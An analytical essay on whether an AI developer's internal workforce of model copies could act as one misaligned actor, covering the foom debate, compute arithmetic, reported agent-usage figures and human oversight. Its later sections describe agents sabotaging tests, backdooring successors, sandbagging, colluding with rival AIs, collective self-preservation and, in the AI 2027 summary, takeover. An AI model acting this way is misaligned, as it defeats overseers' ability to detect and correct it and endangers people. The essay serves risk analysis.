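# One developer's internal AI workforce as a single source of catastrophic risk

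## The question: one AI actor or many

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a large population of AI systems, each more able than the best human experts, running on the same computers that trained them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, introduced the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do. Developers already use their own models to build the next ones, which could lead to such a population. In an old dispute about AI risk, some writers fear one AI system that outgrows everything else in the world, while others expect many developers and many systems to keep each other in check. A company that runs millions of copies of one model doesn't fit neatly into either view.

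### Amodei's country

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, that outperforms a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can use every channel open to a person who works remotely, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It can work independently on tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

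The rest of the definition describes many copies of the model working at once. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training can use the same chips to run millions of copies. Amodei expected clusters of that size by about 2027, and he expected each copy to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or they can "all work together in the same way humans would collaborate". Some groups might get extra training for particular jobs.

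A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and every copy of the model uses the same weights. A copy is one running instance, with its own instructions and working memory. If two people open the same chatbot at the same moment, each gets a separate copy, and the copy helping one person with a tax return has no access to the wedding speech the other is drafting. A copy becomes an agent when someone gives it tools and a job with many steps, such as planning a holiday by searching timetables, comparing prices and filling in the booking form. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models that nobody outside can buy yet.

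A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, like a tutor who notices that the parents only look at marks and starts doing the child's homework. Unipolar and multipolar describe how power is distributed in the wider world. A valley is unipolar if one family owns all the water, and multipolar if five families each own a spring and none can bully the other four.

In January 2026 Amodei returned to his image in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks. He asks the reader to imagine that a literal country of 50 million people appears around 2027, all of them far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. He then considers what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about. The country might have hostile aims of its own. It might follow instructions, in which case terrorists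 could use some of its people. A dictator or a rogue company might have built it to seize power. Even a peaceful country might put millions out of work or concentrate wealth, and the pace of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody planned. Amodei thinks a competent official would call this the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever".

He does not think disaster is the likely outcome, and he rejects the claim that first principles can show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. He also does not expect the country to remake the world overnight. In the 2024 essay he compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, who are of little use once the planes run out. Experiments on living cells cannot be rushed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and physical laws cannot be broken. Laws and human habits also slow things down,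 but he adds that a misaligned AI, unlike an aligned one, might want to break laws or harm people. This matters for takeover because laws and habits restrain only a system that accepts them.

Calling 50 million AI geniuses a "country" treats them as a single actor. Amodei writes that the country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it "chose to do so". A population can choose in that sense only if it can settle on a common aim and hold its members to it. Human countries use governments and armies for this, but not very reliably, and people often defect. Amodei grants that the analogy is imperfect and that the geniuses' motives might range from completely obedient to alien. The actor also differs across the risks he lists, and so do the precautions one would want. In one case the country as a whole has hostile aims, in another terrorists recruit individual geniuses from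 it, and in a third a would-be dictator owns the country but isn't part of it.

### The classic takeover argument

The older argument about AI takeover concerned a single AI system rather than many. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known treatment of the same line of thought.

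1. One project builds an AI system that is good enough at AI research to improve its own design.
2. Each improvement makes the system better at finding the next, so that its ability soon passes anything else in existence.
3. The gains stay inside that one system, because rivals cannot take them over in time.
4. The system therefore holds a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
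5. Its aims are not the ones its makers intended, and it uses its advantage to take lasting control.

Yudkowsky explained the self-improvement step by describing a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly with time. If the speed increases in proportion to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He argued that human science has always left the scientist's brain unchanged, whereas an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with would use each improvement to become better at making further ones.

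He expected a threshold, which he described with a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron sets loose. For an AI, it is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9994, a chain that starts with one improvement ends after about 1,670 improvements on average, since 1 + *k* + *k*² + … adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 1.0006, the expected number of new improvements per round doubles about every 1,150 rounds. A difference of roughly a tenth of one per cent in *k* therefore determines whether the chain is expected to die out or keep growing. Hanson did not dispute that such sums can be written down, but he argued that a real system also meets diminishing returns, and that the loop would have to be much stronger than everything that damps it.

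Yudkowsky had weeks or hours in mind for the AI's rise in capability, which he called "FOOM", but he also held that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson objected that if people could see the AI after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that maintaining security for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Unlike the fast version of the argument, then, the slower version requires a project that can hide its progress from everyone else.

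Yudkowsky remarked that most critics doubted the speed, while Hanson doubted that the gains would stay in one place. Yudkowsky argued that they would, because AI designs at the time varied. He wrote that two AI systems that each see an apple for the first time will form separate concepts of it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. In his view, a system can modify its own code far more easily than it can sell the modification to a system built on other code. The one exception he allowed was that systems built by the same programmers on the same architecture might, with a fair amount of work, pass on what they had learned. That exception, a side remark in 2008, now describes a developer's ordinary AI workforce, because copies of one model share their weights and can all receive an improved set at once.

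Bostrom argued that the faster an AI's capabilities climb, the more likely the leading project is to finish before the runner-up has properly begun, and so to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the debate, Hanson offered a rough yardstick for the size of the lead needed. The world holds about ten billion people, or ten orders of magnitude, so a system able to take over the world must have roughly ten billion times one person's capacity to get things done. A single mind that starts below human level would have to improve enormously to reach that. Amodei's imaginary country, with fifty million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed, gets most of the way there. It has the thinking time of 500 million to 5 billion people, before counting any advantage in talent. Hanson had something closer to economic output in mind, and thinking time is not the same as capacity to act. Still, a population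 of AIs can gain by copying much of the capacity that the classic single system had to gain by becoming smarter.

The last step depends on misalignment, which Yudkowsky took to be the default. In his account, researchers with a shallow understanding of their system let it improve itself haphazardly, and its values drift until it can protect them from further change, after which they stay fixed. Amodei thinks this kind of story assumes too much. It usually involves a model pursuing one narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from their training text. He still worries, on weaker assumptions, that models behave strangely for many reasons and that some of these behaviours will be persistent and destructive. In his view, people can see the danger in a very capable system without knowing in advance which behaviours those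 will be.

### What the arrival of many developers changed

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls the typical scenario of "a decade or two ago", in which a small team builds a system that goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. AI development has not looked much like that. Several companies sell models of similar ability, trained at great expense by broadly similar methods. Amodei describes ability rising smoothly as developers add computing power and training tasks. In 2008, Yudkowsky allowed that researchers might improve an AI smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability, but he thought this less likely and said it would count against his view to some degree. Language models have so far developed more like this than in the way he expected.

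Each of these facts weakens the classic argument. If several developers are near the same level, the first to cross a threshold has rivals close behind. Gradual progress gives those rivals, and governments, time to respond. Similar methods make it easier for one company to use another's discoveries, much as Hanson expected of innovation in general.

Amodei doubts that AI systems would keep one another in check. People do so partly because they differ so much, he argues, whereas AI companies train and align their models with similar techniques, which may fail in similar ways. Because training is costly, all systems may even derive from a handful of base models, in which case different companies' systems could share the same fault. He adds that where attack is easier than defence, a small fraction of misaligned copies could do great harm even if many well-behaved copies defend against them.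 And if each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader may pull further ahead, which he calls a "runaway advantage". He offers no measurements for any of these arguments. His main fear about a runaway advantage is an authoritarian state, but he also lists AI companies as actors to worry about, after the Chinese Communist Party, the democracies that compete in AI, and undemocratic countries with large datacenters. Companies own datacenters and know best how to use the models, but he says they mostly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

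The self-improvement loop has also changed, from Yudkowsky's program that edits its own source code to Amodei's account of a company where each generation of models writes much of the code for the next. Amodei thinks it may be only a year or two until a generation builds its successor autonomously. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a similar idea, an imaginary firm called UberTool. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson meant this as a challenge, asking what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use has taken at least the first step in UberTool's plan.

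A market can therefore have many sellers while each seller's most capable AI labour consists of copies of one model. Suppose five developers each run ten million copies. We could count 50 million workers, five sets of weights, or perhaps five chief executives giving the orders. The five companies compete whichever way we count, but we can't infer from that what ten million copies inside one company could do together, or what one person could do with them.

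There are three views on this puzzle. The first is that the copies amount to one misaligned actor because they share weights and therefore faults. The second is that the copies do as they are told, and the danger comes from the people who command them. The third is that competition between developers keeps power divided. The disagreement depends on four questions: whether copies of one model act as one agent, whether automated research gives one developer a lasting lead, how takeover from inside a laboratory would differ from takeover by a single superintelligence, and who can see and stop an internal workforce.

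## How large a laboratory's AI workforce is and what it does

Amodei's figure of millions of copies follows from the fact that training a model costs far more than running one copy of it. The difference can be used to calculate roughly how many copies a developer could run in principle. Developers run fewer than that, and in the second half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both published figures on the number they run.

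### From one training run to a million workers

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To write one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's weights, also called parameters, or about two operations per parameter. During training, the computer does the same for each token of the training text, then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token in total.

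N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used.

- Training costs about 6 × N × D operations.
- Writing one token with the finished model costs about 2 × N operations.
- The training budget therefore buys about 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens of new text.

With the computing used to train a model, a developer could have it write three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model takes proportionally more computing both to train and to run. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, for example, could write 90 trillion.

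Converting tokens into labour requires a guess about how fast a worker thinks. A worker who thinks at 10 tokens a second, or about seven words, and works 2,000 hours a year would use 72 million tokens a year, so 90 trillion tokens come to about 1.25 million worker-years. If the training took 90 days, the same chips could do all this work in the next 90 days by running nearly 1.2 million copies day and night. Amodei imagined copies that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. The developer could run fewer copies at those speeds, but the total amount of work would be the same.

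These round numbers illustrate the method, and the true figure for a given developer could easily be ten times lower. An agent that has spent three hours on a software fault carries a long record of files and error messages. The computer also has to read that record for every new token, which the figure of 2 × N leaves out. Each copy's record takes up chip memory alongside the weights, so a chip may run out of memory well before its computing capacity is fully used. A developer also can't give all its chips to its agents, because it needs some to serve customers and run experiments, including those the agents propose.

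Reinforcement learning affects the estimate in two opposing ways. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and the developer reinforces the behaviour that scores well. This takes compute beyond the 6 × N × D needed to train on text, so a developer that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for training on text has enough chips for 2.5 million worker-years. But models trained this way tend to reason at length before they answer, so each finished piece of work takes more tokens.

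We can check the guess about speed against one large run at OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, and they generated 130 billion tokens. That is about 41 tokens a second for each agent, four times the speed in the example. At 72 million tokens per worker-year, the agents did about 1,800 worker-years of thinking in under four days. The 90 trillion tokens in the example would be enough for almost 700 such runs.

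The proof has no official standing yet. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI itself announced the solution. Pistillo and colleagues call it machine-verified, meaning that a computer program checked that each step follows from the ones before. This check is strong evidence against an error in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the problem stated in the program is the one mathematicians had in mind. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, considers a solution only once at least two years have passed since its publication, so it could not award the prize before the second half of 2028.

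### How many agents the companies run

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, suggests that developers could report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also gave its own figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Spread evenly over 30,000 agents, that is at least one decision per agent every 80 seconds.

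Thirty thousand agents is far fewer than a million, but still enough to make up a large organisation. The figure may overstate how much work goes on at a given moment. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that around 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for a person to respond. If the count of 30,000 includes waiting agents, perhaps 6,000 are busy at once.

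By November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted, into its shared codebase. This figure is probably the least informative of the set, though it is the one people tend to remember. A model that writes a thousand lines where an engineer would have written fifty raises its share of the code without getting any more done. A share above 90% also has little room to rise, however much the models improve.

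OpenAI measures its agents' work in agent-workdays, which its September 2026 report *Research acceleration* defines as eight hours of agent running time. Until June, the company's researchers worked more total hours than their agents. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and Pistillo and colleagues put the figure for November at 5.7.

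The 3.1 and 5.7 figures may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May. Because agents also work on weekends, a researcher who works five days in seven has about eight agent-workdays for each day in the office. On this reading, just under two agents run day and night for each researcher, and the increase since August is larger than it looks.

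Some researchers use far more than this average. In mid-August the median researcher's agents used a little over $600 of computing a day, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to OpenAI's follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. These amounts are at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, which are presumably higher than its own costs. If a tenth of researchers each direct agents that use at least $23,000 of computing a day, a small number of people direct much of the AI workforce.

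These figures can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic counts agents on one platform at one moment, while OpenAI counts hours per member of its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and covers most of the tools they use. Each company also chose what to count and when to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". The numbers would be more comparable if every developer reported, for example, what share of its research spending goes on computing instead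 of salaries and how its researchers divide their working hours.

### What the agents are good at

OpenAI classified its agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every task, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell over the year and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

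The agents are also getting better at longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when a researcher asked them to monitor a training run, 35% when they had to launch one, and 25% when they had to write the software that runs finished models on chips. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from the same report: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

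OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers learning what a new assistant is good at and no longer giving it other tasks. For its September report, the company had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and it left out cases with an uncertain outcome. In the six months that report covers, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

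The people who work with these agents value them highly. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. When asked separately about computing power, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's supply. Nobody had to make either trade, so the answers reflect enthusiasm more than they measure the agents' value.

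According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI itself.

### What it means that Claude "leads"

The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to the company. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. AL1 and AL2 cover lesser degrees of help. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction while people make the decisions along the way and fit the pieces together. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result.

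AL3, AL4 and AL5 can be compared to how much a head chef leaves to an assistant. At AL3, the assistant makes the sauce and the pastry, while the chef calls out each next step and assembles the plates. At AL4, the chef asks for a three-course vegetarian dinner for forty, tastes things now and then, and approves the food before it leaves the kitchen. At AL5, the assistant notices that bookings are down, invents a new menu, tries it out and puts it on sale, possibly before the chef knows about it.

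Over 90% of Anthropic's AI research is at AL3 or above, and the company found no area at AL5. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the end point as an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and said, "We are not there yet."

"Leads" describes how closely people direct a task. It does not mean that Claude chose the task or worked unsupervised. The 26% figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the company's progress, since a task can take a lot of work and matter very little. Anthropic built the index from written traces of work, such as Slack messages, so it may well miss ideas that nobody wrote down. The steepness of the rise also depends partly on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If many tasks were just below the line in February, a modest improvement in the model would move many of them above it by August.

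A company-wide average can also hide differences between lines of research. Twenty-six per cent might mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that it leads every task in some lines of research while people do most of the work elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues worry about the second possibility, because those lines of research are in effect already automated. They want developers to report levels for each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads throughout.

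Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates them, examined Anthropic's work between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff. It found that AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". This fits Anthropic's claim that none of its research is at AL5, and it makes the 26% look less dramatic.

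### What people still decide

Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of AI research from people to agents a "handoff", and divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Execution has shifted furthest, as the figures on code show. Review is also shifting, with AI monitors checking what agents do and people looking at far less than 0.01% of it. Decision-making has shifted least. It includes setting direction, which means choosing the questions and experiments, and authorisation, which means approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a model release.

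At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They still have most of the ideas, too. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Their colleagues in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last much longer.

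An outside test suggests why people have kept this part of the job. Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave leading AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, along with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to work. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had thought of directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer criticised the work, they added caveats. Both runs left more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

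The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. But OpenAI's staff describe the same weakness, a lack of judgment about what is worth doing, and better scores on well-defined tasks don't show that it is going away. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent study at Anthropic in which agents designed every experiment, and "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played".

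Companies have a commercial reason to keep reducing human input. A research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and once agents do most of the work, that stage is usually the one that needs a person. If a session spends 80% of its time waiting for human input, the obvious way to speed it up is to stop asking for input. At least until something goes wrong, a company that does this first will move faster than its competitors.

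People can also keep the right to decide without making the decision themselves. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, each participant had an AI agent with covert instructions to favour a particular option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. A manager who approves whatever the agents recommend is formally in charge of them, but would do little to stop a bad recommendation. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as its agents take on more of the research, but it has not yet said which decisions.

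## The view that the copies amount to one misaligned actor

When people approve AI agents' work that they can't check, they rely on the agents to share the company's aims. Because a developer's agents are copies of one model, some researchers worry that they could all fail to share those aims. One bad training run could then put the same hidden aim in nearly all of a company's workforce, including the agents that check the other agents.

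### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A developer's best model works inside the company before anyone else can use it.
2. Every copy of that model runs on the same weights, so if training gives the model an aim that the developer did not intend, every copy has it.
3. The copies do most of the company's research, including its safety research and the building of its next model.
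4. People can check only a small part of this work.
5. A single failure in training can therefore become the failure of a whole institution, and the next model may inherit the fault.

Copies of a model can fail together without coordinating, much as hospital staff could if every nurse, pharmacist and auditor had learned from the same textbook and it gave the wrong dose for one drug. Even if they had never met, a nurse would give the wrong dose, the pharmacist would confirm it, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. Copies that could also coordinate would be far more dangerous.

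AI companies have good commercial reasons to use their best models internally first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a model that can do their job is especially useful to the company that built it. To protect its lead, the company may also release less to the public, and some models might never be used outside it. The internal model that OpenAI credits with solving the Navier–Stokes problem shows that a developer can already put an unreleased system to serious use.

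Copies with the same weights share faults, but a shared fault need not give them a common purpose. For example, each copy might aim to have its own work marked as a success. That aim would not unite the copies, and could make them compete, but it could still lead them all to hide the same kind of mistake.

The premise that copies do most of the research is more accurate for carrying out research than for choosing what to research, since people still set priorities at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But agents can influence the next model without setting priorities. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents already generate and filter training data, supply some of the scores that determine which behaviour training reinforces, and build the situations in which developers test new models. People check little of this work. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each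 week, and people read about 50 of them.

The argument doesn't require any copy to be smarter than a person, or the developer to have a monopoly. Five competing developers would have five such workforces. If each workforce had an independent one-in-ten chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned workforce would be 41%.

However, the conclusion concerns only one institution. To show that a takeover could follow, we also need to explain why the copies would have an aim that sets them against people, and what they could do to achieve it.

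### From emulated brains to Magma

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, wrote about groups of like-minded copies in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The copies he had in mind were programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. A firm could train one emulated lawyer, copy her a thousand times, delete the copies when they got tired, and start again from the saved original. Most people would object to being deleted. Emulations that didn't object would be more productive to employ, so Shulman expected competition to favour them. The result could be "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do for a hive. He thought such groups might override human values, but that their internal cooperation could also help solve global coordination problems.

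The copies in Shulman's argument start with a person's wish to stay alive, and selection makes them loyal to the group. A language model doesn't start with that wish, so we can't infer from his argument what copies of the model would want.

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that trains a model, Alex, to do any job a person can do at a computer. Human reviewers score Alex's work, and training reinforces whatever scores well. But reviewers make mistakes, and pointing out an error in a report they liked may lower Alex's score, while keeping quiet won't. Cotra argued that over many such cases, training favours a model that predicts what reviewers will reward and does that, honest or not. She called this "playing the training game". Such a model looks well behaved for as long as people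 can notice and penalise bad behaviour.

Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, including research into better AI. The work speeds up and people understand less and less of it. Eventually the copies could get higher scores by seizing the computers that record the scores than by pleasing the people who award them. Cotra assumed that Magma is racing its competitors, that it takes only fairly basic safety measures, and that this kind of training is enough to produce very capable AI. As her title suggests, she did not claim that takeover would happen regardless of the precautions companies took.

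In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), her colleague Holden Karnofsky asked what a population of such copies could do. To avoid relying on superintelligence, he supposed that each copy was only about as capable as a person. He estimated that the computing used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for a year. This is a few hundred times the 1.25 million worker-years that a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would allow, because he assumed that training took much more computing relative to running a copy. The copies would have no bodies, but they could earn money, recruit human allies, and set up computers where nobody could easily switch them off. Karnofsky argued only that the copies could defeat humanity, and left aside why they would want to.

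### The misalignment cycle

In 2025 Stix and colleagues applied these worries to real AI companies. They describe "scheming" systems, which covertly and strategically pursue aims their developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a system for its own AI research, or even to replace safety researchers. The system could then gain access to more of the company's resources just by doing its job.

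Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" that might follow. Misaligned agents tamper with the data or scores used to train the next model, so that it has similar aims or a hidden backdoor. They also sabotage the tests that might reveal the problem. The company sees good test results and hands its research to the new model, which is more capable and has the same opportunity to shape its successor.

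Some made-up numbers show why the sabotage matters. Suppose that a model built by well-behaved agents has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and that a company whose agents are misaligned has a 50% chance of correcting the problem in the next generation. Over many generations, about 9% of its models would be misaligned, since the long-run share is 5 ÷ (5 + 50). If sabotage reduces the chance of correction to 1%, the share becomes 5 ÷ (5 + 1), or 83%. The whole increase comes from the lower chance of correction, since well-behaved agents still produce a misaligned model 5% of the time.

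Pistillo and colleagues expect recovery to get harder as companies hand over more work. AI reviewers may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. People have more output than they have time to check, so they must either approve it without much thought or pass the checking to more agents. Once agents choose the research questions, it becomes difficult to tell which goals they are pursuing, let alone how well. These problems could arise without an intelligence explosion, though faster research would leave people less time to react.

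The evidence that a cycle could begin is stronger than the evidence that one has begun. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. They also cite findings that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and incidents in which agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies. These are serious failures of testing and control, but an agent that tries to hack a website during a task may have no aim beyond it, and the incidents don't involve an agent passing an aim on to its successor.

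### OpenBrain and Agent-4

The fullest account of how a misaligned workforce could take over is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a piece of fiction written as a forecast. The scenario follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started again many times until they had a version they found plausible. OpenBrain's competitors start out three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind when OpenBrain faces its most important decision.

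In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, since research needs more than code. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking about 50 times as fast. OpenBrain's algorithms now improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI. The company can't go faster because it lacks the computing power for more experiments.

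Three hundred thousand copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed have the thinking time of 15 million people. That is far short of the ten billion in Hanson's yardstick for taking over the world, even allowing for Agent-4's greater talent. Its position inside OpenBrain matters more, because it does much of the company's daily work, runs its cybersecurity, and is about to design its next model.

OpenBrain's training leads the copies to act as a collective. Agent-3 practises on research problems that a thousand copies must solve together, and Agent-4 trains in simulated corporations made up of its own copies. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because shutdowns are routine in this kind of work and a copy that resisted would get in the way. The collective does try to preserve itself and gain resources, for much the same reasons that human organisations do. Survival and resources help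 it achieve its other goals, and groups that neglect them tend to lose out. This is close to Shulman's superorganism, except that these copies never feared death in the first place.

The copies also share a memory, and they reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people cannot read as they would read English. OpenBrain's staff start to talk about what "Agent-4" thinks, much as a journalist might write about what the Treasury thinks. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this usage by arguing that the collective is far more uniform than any human organisation. That is a reasonable description of the collective they imagined, but real copies might not behave this way.

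Agent-4's aims also come from its training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Only a small part of the training concerns honesty, and OpenBrain can check honesty only in fairly narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up with drives to complete tasks, advance AI research, and gain knowledge and influence. It treats the company's rules as a chief executive might treat regulations that get in the way of profit. It does not try to escape, because it expects OpenBrain to trust it with more and more. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

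OpenBrain's researchers get a hint of this when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and find that the copies do better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 may have been underperforming on purpose. Probes of the model's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to have them. But the probes often raise false alarms, and nobody has proof. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Stopping could give DeepCent the lead, while continuing would let a possibly hostile workforce design its own replacement.

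### Two votes and two bargains

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then wins the trust of officials, mainly by being very useful to them. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this part of the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

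DeepCent's AI, also misaligned, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against people. They propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed model, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though the public thinks it will serve both nations. In 2030, after robots have taken over most of the economy, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

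In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory, so the copies have to message each other in English. Researchers then take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions all tell the same simple lie, that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict one another on the details. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The American government makes up for this by shutting down the trailing companies' advanced AI projects and having them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power.

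OpenBrain later builds an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, while DeepCent's model remains misaligned. It secretly offers to betray the Chinese government in return for a share of space resources. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House. People survive and mostly prosper, although a small committee controls the AIs.

The slowdown works because OpenBrain stops the copies from communicating in secret and questions them separately. A workforce of copies is easier to cross-examine than a single mind, as long as people do it before the copies control the monitoring. Competition protects people much less. It gives the committee a reason to continue, and in both endings the rival AI makes a deal with the leading AI that harms people.

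The bargains rest on the demanding assumption that each side can trust the other to keep its word. To secure that trust, the AIs design a new model that enforces their agreement and chips that can run only that model. If AIs couldn't make commitments this reliable, two misaligned systems might have more reason to expose each other.

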